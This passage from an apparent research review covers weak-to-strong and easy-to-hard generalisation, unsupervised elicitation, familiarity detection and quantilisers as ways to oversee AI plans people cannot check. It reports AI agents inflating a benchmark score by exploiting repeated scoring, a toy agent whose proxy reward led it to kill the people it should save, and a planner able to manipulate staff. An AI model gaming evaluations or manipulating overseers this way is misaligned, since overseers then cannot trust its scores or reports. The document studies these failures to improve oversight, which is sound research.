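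$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{weak supervisor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{weak supervisor}}$$

If the supervisor is right 60% of the time, the student is right 75% and the ceiling model 80%, the PGR is $15/20 = 0.75$. A student scores 0 if it only copies its supervisor and 1 if it does as well as it would have after seeing the correct answers.

The models belonged to the GPT-4 family, and the largest had used about ten million times as much computing power in its initial training as the smallest. The results varied a lot by task:

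| Task | PGR with ordinary training | Effect of the best method tried |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language benchmarks | above 0.2 even for very weak supervisors, often above 0.5 for the largest students | from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8 for the widest gap |
| Chess puzzles | near 0 for the weakest supervisors, sometimes above 0.4 for small gaps | clear improvement for large students |
| Predicting preferences between ChatGPT responses | about 0.1, almost never above 0.2 | a gain of 0.1 to 0.2 |

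On the language benchmarks, the best method rewarded the student for being confident in its own answers, even when they contradicted the labels. In chess, using a series of intermediate-sized models, each training the next, helped. For the ChatGPT preferences, the researchers first trained the student on the conversations without ratings. None of these methods worked in every setting.

The weak result on preferences is the most relevant to the laboratory, because that task is the closest to learning what people judge to be good. But a high score on it would also be the least informative, because the "correct" labels were people's preferences. A PGR of 1 would only show that the student predicted approval as well as a model trained on approval directly.

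Burns and colleagues also found that students imitated their supervisors' errors. When the gap between the models was wide, the student's accuracy often rose and then fell within the first pass through the data. Stopping at the best moment would have raised the PGR by about 0.05 on preferences and 0.15 on the language benchmarks, but finding that moment requires the hidden labels. With unlimited data, ordinary training should end in perfect imitation and a PGR of 0. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) similarly concludes, from a mathematical analysis, that the main limits come from the weak model and the training objective, and that the student should not be trained for too long.

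PGR also does not show which mistakes remain. Suppose a supervisor judges 100 plans and gets 40 wrong. Thirty of these are scattered slips, and the other ten are bad plans that it accepted because they were well written. A student that corrects every slip but learns to accept every well-written bad plan gets 90 right. If the ceiling is 100, its PGR is $30/40 = 0.75$. A planner trained to get high ratings from this student would learn to produce well-written bad plans.

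### Learning where the supervisor goes wrong

Later researchers tried to identify when the student should ignore its supervisor. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) uses a classifier that estimates whether the strong model already knows the answer to a question. The researchers trained the classifier on one set of science questions and tested it on other subjects, including reading comprehension and mathematics. It generalised to some degree, both to new subjects and to harder questions.

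In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave the whole problem to nine AI agents built on Claude Opus 4.6. The task was again to predict which of two chat responses people prefer, this time with much smaller models. Two of the human researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods, the best of which reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 after five days, or 800 hours of combined work, and cost about \$18,000.

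One of the agents' methods, which scored 0.78, resembles the familiarity proposal because it estimates how often the supervisor is wrong, based on features of each case such as the supervisor's confidence and whether the strong model gives the same answer when the question is reworded. It then uses Bayes' rule to combine the supervisor's label with the strong model's own answer.

Suppose the strong model gives response A a 30% chance of being better, and the supervisor picks A. In a case where the supervisor is reliable, it might pick A 80% of the time when A is better and 10% of the time when B is. Its choice then raises the chance that A is better to 77%. In a case where it is unreliable, it might pick A 80% of the time when A is better and 60% of the time when B is, which raises the chance to only 36%. The less reliable the supervisor, the more the method relies on the strong model.

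The method has no correct labels to check its error rates against, so it chooses the rates that best explain the supervisor's labels, given the strong model's opinions. If those opinions contain little information, the method has little to correct the labels with. This happened in a full-scale test on Claude Sonnet 4, using a dataset about which responses people find helpful. Because the model's initial opinions were too weak, the improvement was half a point, which could have been chance. The researchers suspect that they asked for those opinions in a poor way and that letting the model reason first might help.

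A learner of this kind would also need its own opinion about the intricate plan. It may have one about whether the steps interact, since that is a factual question and its training could have given it relevant knowledge. It is less clear where it would get an opinion about what the laboratory should want, other than from what people have written on the subject.

The PGR of 0.97 is also somewhat inflated. The agents never saw the hidden labels, but they could submit predictions as often as they liked and see each score. They used this to cheat in several ways. On mathematics problems, one agent found that the most frequent answer was often correct. On programming problems, an agent grouped the solutions by which model had written them and worked out which groups were more often right. Agents also repeated runs with different random seeds and kept the best. If the scores of 100 equally good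 runs vary by chance with a standard deviation of two points, the best run will look about five points better than it is.

In a stronger test, the researchers applied two of the methods to new subjects, adjusting only the methods' settings. One worked on both mathematics and programming. The other worked only on mathematics because it relied on the strong model's unaided judgements, which were much worse for programming. So at least one method used something general about weak supervision. But scores guided the search for that method, and nobody could supply scores for uncheckable plans. Developers would have to choose a method using other data and hope that it works on the plans.

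### From easy cases to harder ones

A laboratory may have verdicts it fully trusts only for easy plans. Training on correct answers to easy questions and testing on hard ones is called *easy-to-hard generalisation*. Hase, Bansal and colleagues studied it in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* (2024), and Sun and colleagues also studied it that year.

Unlike in weak-to-strong training, the labels contain no systematic mistakes for the learner to copy. But easy cases may not reveal what makes the hard ones hard. In the laboratory, every plan without a comparison group has a flaw visible on one page. A learner trained on these plans could learn "reject plans that won't give the laboratory what it wants" or "reject plans that lack a standard component". Both rules give the right answer for every easy plan, but the second would wrongly accept the intricate plan.

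Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, accept that easy-to-hard methods have improved accuracy on many tasks, but suspected that the usual datasets were too favourable to these methods. They used a *probe*, a simple classifier that takes a language model's internal activity as input. They trained it on statements about which of two numbers is larger, then applied it to much harder material.

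In one test, the probe, which had been trained on comparing numbers, had to tell malicious sequences of computer commands from safe ones. With a model of 70 billion parameters, it ranked a random safe sequence above a random malicious one 87% of the time, compared with 67% for a model of 8 billion. That a probe trained on numbers can detect malicious commands suggests that large models represent something like "true" in a fairly general way. But the same approach failed when something else in the text was more prominent than the truth.

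One such test used pairs of solutions to school mathematics problems, one right and one wrong. When the researchers added a remark to the prompt that a character agreed with one of the solutions, chosen at random, the accuracy of most methods fell by more than ten percentage points. Extra punctuation mostly lowered accuracy by less than five points, and a change of grammatical tense mostly by less than two. In another test, the prompt asked whether a politician's claim was accurate, but the probe's answers matched the claim's political leaning better than its accuracy.

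A testbed for harmful generalisation exposes such failures using cases where the intended rule and a tempting alternative give different answers. GENIES is an earlier example. The laboratory could build its own from plans it can check, for instance by having someone rewrite bad plans in excellent prose and good ones in clumsy prose. A learner that had only learned to trust good writing would then do badly. The method is limited because someone has to think of the tempting alternative first, so a learner might pass a hundred such tests and still rely on a feature that no one thought of.

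### Labels without people

If human labels mislead a capable model, developers might do better without them. *Unsupervised elicitation* is the attempt to draw out what a model has already learned without giving it any labels. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) had a model label a dataset itself and then trained the model on those labels.

Their algorithm looks for a set of labels that fit together. It scores a labelled dataset $D$ as

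$$U(D) = \alpha\, P(D) - I(D)$$

$P(D)$ is high when the model can predict each label from all the others, which suggests that the labels follow a single concept. $I(D)$ counts contradictions, such as when two different answers to the same problem are both labelled true. The weight $\alpha$ determines how much each part matters. Without $I(D)$, the algorithm could give every item the same label, which would make the labels perfectly predictable but useless. The search starts with a few random labels, then repeatedly picks an item, gives it the label that best fits the rest, and resolves any contradiction this causes. This procedure resembles the method that Qiu, Ismail and colleagues later connected to reflective equilibrium.

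| Task | Accuracy after training on the model's own labels | Accuracy after training on other labels |
|---|---|---|
| Is this solution to a mathematics problem correct? | 77.0% | 78.1% (correct labels) |
| Is this answer true, or a common misconception? | 90.9% | 92.0% (correct labels) |
| Which response is more helpful and harmless? | 68.0% | 65.5% (one person's label per item) |
| Which of two blog posts did a man write? | 79.7% | 80.5% (correct labels) |

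The researchers were very sceptical at first because the results were so good. They reran the experiments on copies of the data with the labels removed, and one of them independently reproduced the findings with different code.

The blog task is the most interesting because people are bad at it. Five annotators were right about 60% of the time, so the model was more accurate than their labels could have taught it to be. This is good evidence that a model can get past the limits of human judgement when it has learned the relevant concept from its training text. But researchers could check the model's answers because the bloggers had stated their own gender, and there is no such record of whether to accept the intricate plan.

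The researchers also designed a task to defeat the method. They imagined someone who loves poems about the sun, and labelled a poem as better whenever it contained the word "sun". Without labels, the model had no information about this preference and did no better than chance. The same could be true of some of the laboratory's values. The model may have learned what people generally consider a good research plan, but not which risks this laboratory is willing to take.

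They then used the method to train a reward model without human labels, and used that reward model to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average, this assistant scored as well as one trained with high-quality human labels, though it did better on chat and safety and worse on mathematics and programming. The scores came from another reward model, so they show only that the two assistants were about equally good by that model's standard.

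Canavan and colleagues tested unsupervised methods on the same hard datasets as the probe. They used several kinds of probe and a relative of this algorithm that needs less compute and that other work had found about as accurate. The remark about a character's agreement misled most of these as well. Most also did badly at detecting malicious commands when 99% or all of the unlabelled examples were safe, and none ranked the pairs correctly more than 75% of the time. Poor detection on such unbalanced data would matter to a laboratory whose archive contains mostly sound plans.

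They also mixed mathematics with political statements, such as typically liberal or conservative claims about what society ought to do. A good method should assign high confidence to its answers about the mathematics and low confidence to its answers about the politics. Every method they tried was almost as confident about the political statements as about the mathematical ones. The researchers admit that the mixture was artificial, and they did not test methods that retrain the whole model. The result is still a bad sign for any attempt to extend these methods to values, because a learner should be able to report that there may be no correct answer when reasonable ways of reflecting lead to different verdicts.

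Combining several methods helped with some of these problems but solved none reliably. In an application where nobody knows the answers, such a failure could go unnoticed until it caused serious harm.

### What the hidden labels leave out

All these tests imitate the laboratory's problem imperfectly, and most of the differences make the tests easier than the real thing.

Human errors may be easier to imitate than a small model's. In the 2023 experiments, larger students copied fewer of their supervisors' mistakes than smaller students did, but this may not hold when the supervisors are human. Large language models are trained on an enormous amount of text written by people and very little written by small models, so they have probably learned in detail what people wrongly believe and when. Burns and colleagues warn that a future model could therefore learn to predict human judgements much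 more readily than their students learned to predict weak models. Consistent with this, the students in their early experiments generalised better when the supervisor's errors were hard to imitate.

Human errors are also systematic, so they don't average out over many examples. Researchers can imitate this by giving the supervisor a shared bias, as Carro and colleagues did when they planted mistaken beliefs in their participants. Replacing the small model with real people of limited knowledge would also help. Burns and colleagues suggest having eight-year-olds supervise the strongest models.

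Another difference is that people know the hidden answers. The student may have read similar questions and their answers, and would then only need to recall human knowledge, whereas judging the intricate plan would require knowledge that no human has. As a partial check, Burns and colleagues used an older image classifier to supervise models that had learned from images without any labels. The students still became clearly more accurate than their supervisor, so leaked answers cannot explain all of the effect.

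The staff could at least measure how quickly a learner's accuracy falls as cases get harder. For example, a learner trained on flaws that take up to an hour to find might judge 90% of plans correctly when the flaws take a day to find, 84% when they take a week and 71% when they take a month. Accuracy that falls faster at each step would be a reason not to rely on the learner for cases harder than those tested. Steady accuracy would be encouraging, but every plan in the test would still have a flaw that somebody had found.

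UK AISI regards much of this as unsettled. In its research agenda, it asks for evidence on when weak-to-strong and consistency methods work, how large the remaining errors are, and whether an adversary could exploit them. The last question matters a great deal for planners, because a planner that searches for high-scoring plans behaves like an adversary even if nobody intends it to. Burns and colleagues measured the accuracy of their reward models but did not train anything against them.

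### Predicting how moral views change

Researchers have no correct label to withhold for a question of value, so the obvious alternative is to withhold what people came to think later.

ProgressGym (2024) takes this approach on a historical scale, testing whether models can predict later moral views from earlier ones. The analogy with deliberation is fairly close. An earlier period's view is like an initial judgement and a later period's is like a considered one, and the model has to learn how the first tends to change into the second.

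The crudest approval predictor would fail this test because it assumes that people will go on thinking what they think now. To succeed, a model would have to find patterns in how people's views changed in the past, perhaps that they extend protections to groups they had previously excluded, and apply those patterns to changes it had not seen. The familiarity proposal needs a similar ability.

Even if a model trained on past moral views correctly predicted later ones, that wouldn't show that the later views were better. In the early twentieth century, eugenics gained wide support among educated people in several countries. A model trained on nineteenth-century views would have scored well in 1920 if it had predicted this support, and badly if it had predicted that eugenics would be rejected. Choosing a later date for the test would reverse the result, but the standard would still be whatever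 people thought at that date. Moral views also change because of wars, new technology, wealth and propaganda, so a model could predict many changes correctly without having learned the moral reasons for them.

Researchers could make the test more informative by scoring different kinds of change separately. When people abandoned a moral view after learning that it rested on a factual mistake, there is good reason to call the later view a correction. A model that predicts those changes well, and predicts the effects of propaganda only when asked for a forecast rather than a recommendation, would be more trustworthy than another model with the same overall score. Someone would still have to sort the changes, and people will disagree about how to sort the most important ones. The test would also need models trained without any text from the later period, because the training data of current language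 models already includes how the debate about slavery ended.

### Extending concepts as people would

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* (2026), describes much of philosophy as working out how to apply familiar concepts to unfamiliar cases. People have intuitions about honesty or harm in ordinary situations, and they look for a reflective equilibrium to decide how those concepts apply in strange ones. A machine learning researcher would call this generalising outside the training distribution. AI systems will have to do it often, because they will face decisions unlike any that people have made.

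Carlsmith writes of "human-like" philosophy rather than correct philosophy because there may be no correct way to extend some concepts. In his example, people who start with the same moral practices could refine them in different ways and disagree about whether it is acceptable to use pigs in medical experiments. They may still care about having the question settled in their own way, even if they can't describe it. An AI system could therefore reason without error and still reach conclusions that people would never endorse.

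He divides the problem into capability and disposition. A system needs to be good at the kind of philosophy people would endorse on reflection, and it must tend to do that kind rather than another. He expects sufficiently advanced systems to become capable of it by default, since a system that surpasses people at everything else could presumably also predict how people would extend their concepts. Getting the system to use this ability is harder. Weak-to-strong training faces the same type of problem, because the student model may be able to produce the right answer but still has to be induced to give it.

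Forethought's *Can AI do philosophy?* is optimistic about AI's philosophical ability for related reasons. Philosophy needs no laboratory equipment, so AI systems could do it quickly, and whatever lets people know things about philosophy can plausibly be copied. Even a more powerful version of today's models might make competent philosophical decisions, although it would not settle every question.

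The feature that makes philosophy fast also makes it hard to test. Carlsmith compares it with forecasting, where nobody can yet check a prediction about the distant future, but researchers can check similar predictions about next month. Ethics has no similar cases that researchers can check. People can observe how moral opinion changes and where it converges, but this doesn't show whether the consensus is right. Tests based on moral history have the same limitation.

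Carlsmith nevertheless thinks the required standard is lower than some alignment researchers have assumed. A system's concept of honesty has to lead to safe behaviour in the cases that actually arise, under the amount of optimisation the system actually applies, but it doesn't have to match the human concept in every conceivable case. A system can recognise that the worst behaviour, such as killing people or escaping from human control, is wrong without any subtle philosophy. People already get many philosophical questions wrong, and most of these mistakes can be corrected later. When a system is unsure, it can often ask a human.

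His main exception is manipulation. Suppose the laboratory's planner can predict how the staff will react to anything it tells them. They will accept a plan if it describes the benefits first and reject the same plan if it describes the risks first. It has to choose an order, and there may be no neutral one. It could ask the staff which order they would consider fair, but their answer may depend on how it words the question. Human practice offers little guidance, because no adviser has been able to predict a client's reactions so well. In some cases, the staff might not even be able to understand the choice they were asked to make.

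Researchers could partly test whether a system extends the concept of fair influence as people do. They could give it many examples of influence that people clearly consider fair or unfair, ask it to judge borderline cases, and compare its verdicts with those that careful people reach after discussing the same cases. Carlsmith also suggests letting systems reflect on their own principles in a contained setting to see where they end up. Agreement in such tests would be evidence that a system extends the concept much as people do, at least in cases people can follow. It would be weaker evidence about cases too complex for people to follow, where two concepts that agreed throughout the test could give different verdicts.

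To deal with this, he suggests that developers first build systems that are safe enough for work that doesn't depend on a close match with human concepts, and then use them to study how to get a closer match. This would let people postpone questions such as how to govern the settlement of space. It works less well for manipulation, because the systems helping with the research could already influence the researchers.

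## Recognising unfamiliar situations and acting cautiously

Even if developers cannot test a system on cases that people cannot evaluate, they can make it act carefully when it meets one. The system must first recognise such cases. The familiarity score is meant to identify them, but the familiarity proposal doesn't explain how to measure it.

### Measuring familiarity

The simplest measure is the time people need to reach a confident verdict. A reader at the laboratory needs minutes to reject the plan that has no comparison group, and a day to judge the plan with the misread figure. But a reader who overlooks a problem also finishes early. The staff would probably accept the intricate plan about as quickly and confidently as a sound plan of the same length, so response times would not show that it is unfamiliar.

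Developers could instead measure how much readers disagree about a plan. If a share $p$ of readers accept it, two readers picked at random disagree with probability $2p(1-p)$. This is 50% when readers are evenly split, 18% when nine in ten accept, and zero when everyone accepts, as with the intricate plan. Disagreement can also be high in familiar situations, since people who have thought about abortion for years still disagree about it.

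Developers can also train several reward models on the same verdicts, from different random starting points, and check where their scores disagree. If three models score one plan 7, 7 and 6 and another 9, 8 and 2, the verdicts probably provide little information about the second plan. However, the models all learn the same mistakes from those verdicts, so if the staff reliably accept plans like the intricate one, every model will give it a high score.

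A detector can also compare a new case with the training data, so it would flag a plan with 5,000 steps if every earlier plan had fewer than 100. But every new plan is unusual in some way, and most of the differences don't matter. Armstrong (2026), in *Value generalisation Theory of Change*, therefore wants a system to recognise when a situation differs from its training data in a way relevant to values. One of his examples is an image classifier trained on photographs of wolves in snow, which then labels any animal on a light background a wolf. It would mislabel a husky in snow, and the snow that causes the error also makes the photograph resemble the training data.

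Sometimes the difference appears only after the system has acted. In an experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), an agent had to visit coloured spheres in the correct order, and during training it could follow an expert that did so. The researchers then replaced the expert with an "anti-expert" that always took a wrong order. The agent kept following it despite negative rewards. Even the paper's ideal agent follows the anti-expert at first and reacts only after a negative reward. That is acceptable in a game, but in the laboratory the intricate plan could ruin the samples before the system reacts.

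A misleading description can hide the difference as well. According to legend, Plato defined a human as a featherless biped, and Diogenes held up a plucked chicken in reply. In *Value generalisation 2*, Armstrong described the chicken to the language model Claude Fable 5 as a small, pale fellow whom Diogenes held by the neck and called too stupid to be human. The model concluded that the fellow was human and suggested that Diogenes use a chicken instead. A commenter objected that people who see a chicken have far more information than a model that reads a few words about one. This is a reasonable defence of the model, but a research planner's staff also see little more than the planner's description of a plan.

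A situation can also be familiar to a machine but not to people. Armstrong points out that with enough extra training images, a classifier could tell wolves from huskies without getting better at handling new situations, because the test images would no longer be new to it. Similarly, a planner could practise on a million simulated plans with thousands of interacting steps. Its detector would then rate the intricate plan as ordinary, even though nobody at the laboratory could follow any of the million. To measure familiarity to people, developers would have to compare new plans only with plans that people have understood and checked.

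### A toy experiment in value correction

Armstrong used a small computer game called "Humans" to test whether an agent could notice and correct a mistake in its own learned reward. People fleeing danger enter the screen from the left, and the player has to get them past obstacles and off the right-hand side before they expire. One command makes the rightmost person drill through the obstacle in front, and another makes that person explode, which clears more obstacles but kills them and anyone nearby. The true reward is the number of people saved. Each rescue extends a yellow score bar at the top of the screen, and each explosion makes a large yellow frowning face appear to remind human players that they have made a mistake.

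A person played the game well several times and labelled each rescue as an increase in reward. The system trained a reward model on the ten frames before and after each rescue, and the model identified rescues in new recordings almost perfectly. But it had mostly learned to respond to the growing yellow bar. The model rarely responded to artificial images Armstrong made in which someone escaped but the bar stayed the same.

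The frowning face covered the score bar with yellow, and the reward model responded to it more strongly than to a real rescue. An agent trained on this *proxy reward* therefore learned to blow up everyone it was supposed to save. When Armstrong trained the reward model several times, only some of the resulting models rewarded the explosion itself, but all of them responded to the face, which caused the worst behaviour. Disagreement between the models would therefore have been a poor warning.

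The correction began by comparing the events that scored highly in the human recordings with those that scored highly when the agent maximised the proxy. Armstrong sorted the images into four sets of about 400, by source (recordings or agent) and game level (0–9 or 10–19). A classifier learned to separate the agent's events from the human ones in its first pass through the data, but took longer to separate the two groups of levels. The agent's events were therefore more unusual than a change of level would explain.

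This did not prove that anything was wrong, since the agent might have found a clever new way to save people. Armstrong notes that the system could have asked a person at this point, but he wanted to see how far it could get without help. The system added the suspicious events to the original training data, labelled them as low reward, and trained a *corrected reward*. An agent trained on this reward drilled constantly, which is close to the best strategy. The classifier could not easily tell this agent's high-scoring events from those in the human recordings.

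The system now had two candidate rewards and no certainty about which was right. Armstrong compared several ways of combining them. One was a weighted average, which in outline is

$$w\,\frac{V_p(\pi)}{V_p^*} + (1-w)\,\frac{V_c(\pi)}{V_c^*}$$

where $V_p(\pi)$ is the average proxy reward that strategy $\pi$ collects in an episode, $V_p^*$ is the most that any strategy could collect, and $V_c$ and $V_c^*$ are the same quantities for the corrected reward. Dividing by the maximum puts both rewards on a common scale. The other approach was to maximise whichever reward was lower, either at each moment or over the whole episode.

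To see how the choice matters, suppose exploding people gets 100% of the possible proxy reward and none of the corrected reward, while drilling gets 100% of the corrected reward and 30% of the proxy reward, because rescues also extend the bar.

| Rule | Value of exploding | Value of drilling |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| Proxy counts double | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| Corrected reward counts double | 0.33 | 0.77 |
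| Worst case over the episode | 0 | 0.30 |

Armstrong's results followed this pattern. Under both worst-case rules, the agent saved people almost every time, and it did nearly as well under the average that favoured the corrected reward. The average that favoured the proxy was disastrous. With equal weights, results were middling and varied widely, because training pulled the agent both towards saving people and towards blowing them up.

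The experiment shows that an agent can sometimes recover from a bad reward using only its original data and its own behaviour. It is weaker evidence that the agent learned what a rescue is. A reader who reran the code found that the corrected reward responded to the bar growing without a rescue about as strongly as the proxy did (0.597 versus 0.578), and still barely responded to a rescue when the bar didn't grow. Adding more of the low-reward examples, up to Armstrong's original 720, didn't help. They all came from games the agent had played, where a rescue never happened without the bar growing. The examples could therefore teach the model to avoid the face, but not to separate rescues from the bar. Adding as few as 40 artificial images of rescues with a frozen bar, labelled as good, made the model respond to those rescues and cut its response to the bar alone from 0.516 to 0.191.

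The laboratory's problem is harder in other ways. Armstrong could check the outcome because anyone can see whether a character has left the screen alive. The correction also treats the high-scoring human examples as right. If the staff had wrongly accepted many intricate plans in the past, a new one would look like those examples. Labelling unusual successes as failures would also lead the system to reject a brilliant plan as readily as a harmful one.

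### Asking a person or abstaining

When a system detects something unusual, it can stop and ask. Saunders, Sastry and colleagues studied a version of this for agents that are still learning. A person watched an agent play Atari games for four hours and blocked actions that would have been catastrophic. A separate model was then trained to imitate the person's blocking decisions, because watching all of the agent's training could take more than a year. This saves labour, but the model is trained only on the kinds of catastrophe that the person recognised.

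Whether asking helps depends on what the person can find. Suppose again that a bad plan does 10 times as much harm as a good one does good. A reader who can check the plan rejects 60% of bad plans and 5% of good ones. If the plan is uncheckable, she still rejects 5% of good ones but catches no bad ones. Leaving out the cost of her time, the average results are:

| Choice | 5% chance that the plan is bad | 20% chance that the plan is bad |
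|---|---|---|
| Carry it out | 0.45 | −1.20 |
| Ask, if she can check it | 0.70 | −0.04 |
| Ask, if she cannot check it | 0.40 | −1.24 |
| Abstain | 0 | 0 |

Asking a reader about a plan she cannot check is slightly worse than not asking, because she rejects a few good plans and no bad ones. If the risk is high, the laboratory does best not to act on the plan. Its staff may also feel safer after she approves a plan, although her approval adds no information.

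Asking people a question they can answer may help more than asking for their approval. *Value generalisation 2* describes the useful skill as bringing a person in with enough understanding of the situation to judge it. The planner could report that thousands of steps interact in ways it cannot summarise, and ask whether the laboratory wants to try a small version first. The staff can answer without understanding the interactions. Developers would still have to limit which questions the planner can choose, because an agent that can influence the answers can influence its own goal, as Armstrong and colleagues showed.

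If 1% of plans are unfamiliar, and a detector flags 90% of those and 5% of the rest, only about 15% of its warnings are correct. With so many false alarms, readers may start approving flagged plans without much thought. Abstaining also isn't always safe. The laboratory can usually set a plan aside, but a self-driving car in fast traffic has to keep making decisions.

### Preparing for the worst candidate

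A system that can't ask or abstain has to choose under uncertainty. Suppose it has several candidate rewards $R_1, \dots, R_n$, perhaps from different models of how people make mistakes. A worst-case rule chooses

$$\max_\pi \; \min_i \; R_i(\pi)$$

If one plan scores 10 under the first candidate and −20 under the second, and another scores 4 and 3, the rule picks the second plan, even if the second candidate is rather unlikely.

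This protects the laboratory only if at least one candidate gives the harmful plan a low score. If every candidate comes from the staff's verdicts and scores the intricate plan highly, the plan's worst score is high. Adding candidates creates the opposite problem. If the set contains both a reward $R$ and its exact negative, which behaviour alone can't rule out, the worst score of any plan is at most zero, so the rule never prefers a useful plan to one that scores zero under both. Developers therefore have to exclude absurd candidates without excluding the correct one, and they have no formula for doing so.

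A less extreme method subtracts a penalty for uncertainty from each score. A plan with a score of 9 and a penalty of 5 then ranks below one with a score of 7 and a penalty of 1. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) applies this kind of penalty to *best-of-N sampling*, in which a model generates $N$ responses and a reward model picks one. Its mathematical analysis finds benefits over ordinary selection in a simplified setting. As with disagreement between reward models, the penalty helps only if the uncertainty estimate is high where the scores are wrong.

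### Quantilisers

A *quantiliser* limits how hard a system searches for high scores. Developers start with a distribution of actions they trust, such as plans written by experienced researchers. The quantiliser ranks actions by expected score and picks at random from the top fraction $q$, keeping the relative probabilities of the original distribution. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) gives a formal version of this definition.

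Let $P(a)$ be the probability of action $a$ under the trusted distribution, $Q(a)$ its probability under the quantiliser, and $c(a)$ its true cost, which is never negative. Keeping only the top fraction $q$ can multiply an action's probability by at most $1/q$, so

$$\sum_a Q(a)\,c(a) \;\le\; \frac{1}{q}\sum_a P(a)\,c(a)$$

If the trusted distribution has a one in a million chance of disaster, a quantiliser with $q = 0.01$ has at most a one in ten thousand chance. It reaches that limit only if all the disastrous actions are in the top 1%.

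A quantiliser doesn't require anyone to know which actions are disastrous, and its scores can even come from an approval predictor. If one candidate in 1,000 is a bad plan with a top score, a quantiliser with $q = 0.01$ picks such a plan 10% of the time, compared with about 63% for a planner that takes the best of 1,000 candidates. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares the method with taking a random apple from a large heap containing one rotten apple. The chosen apple is very likely safe, even if nobody can confirm that any particular apple is.

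*Embedded Agency* also asks where a trusted distribution would come from. Plans by human researchers seem a reasonable start, but their true risk includes harm that nobody noticed. If 2% of them cause such harm, the limit at $q = 0.01$ is 200%, so it gives no protection. A language model that imitates researchers adds errors of its own, and selecting for high scores may favour those errors. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017), which studies quantilising agents whose reward signal may be wrong, leaves open how an agent could adjust its threshold as it gains experience.

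Repeated use also weakens the guarantee. With a one in ten thousand risk each time, 10,000 independent decisions have about a 63% chance of at least one disaster. If a quantiliser chooses each step of a plan separately, the $1/q$ factors multiply. Even a mild $q = 0.5$ at each of 20 steps can raise the risk of a disastrous sequence by a factor of $2^{20}$, or about a million. Quantilising over whole plans is safer.

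The price is lower quality. If the quality of plans follows a normal distribution and the scores are accurate, the average results are:

| Fraction $q$ | Average quality, in standard deviations above the mean | Largest increase in risk |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.75 | 10 times |
| 1% | 2.67 | 100 times |
| 0.1% | 3.37 | 1,000 times |

Each further tenfold increase in the possible risk brings a smaller improvement. *From Curiosity to Caution* proves a related limit for its normally distributed setting, where selecting from $N$ responses, whatever the method, can gain at most $\sqrt{2 \ln N}$ standard deviations on average. This limit is 3.0 standard deviations for 100 responses and 4.3 for 10,000. If plans differ in this way, restricting the search therefore sacrifices less than one might expect. It sacrifices much more if a few rare plans are far better than all the others, as a cure for a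 disease would be.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) does not expect quantilisers to be a worthwhile safeguard, because they restrict an agent's planning in all situations. It mentions training agents with robust criteria as another way to handle uncertainty. The objection is strong for routine work, where a laboratory would lose quality on thousands of plans that were never dangerous.

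Developers could lose less performance by quantilising only when a case seems unfamiliar, but the protection would then depend on the familiarity measure. The planner could search without limits whenever an intricate plan resembled an ordinary one, and training for high scores might favour such plans. For plans that developers could not reverse, always limiting the search would be safer, even if many of those plans turned out to be harmless.
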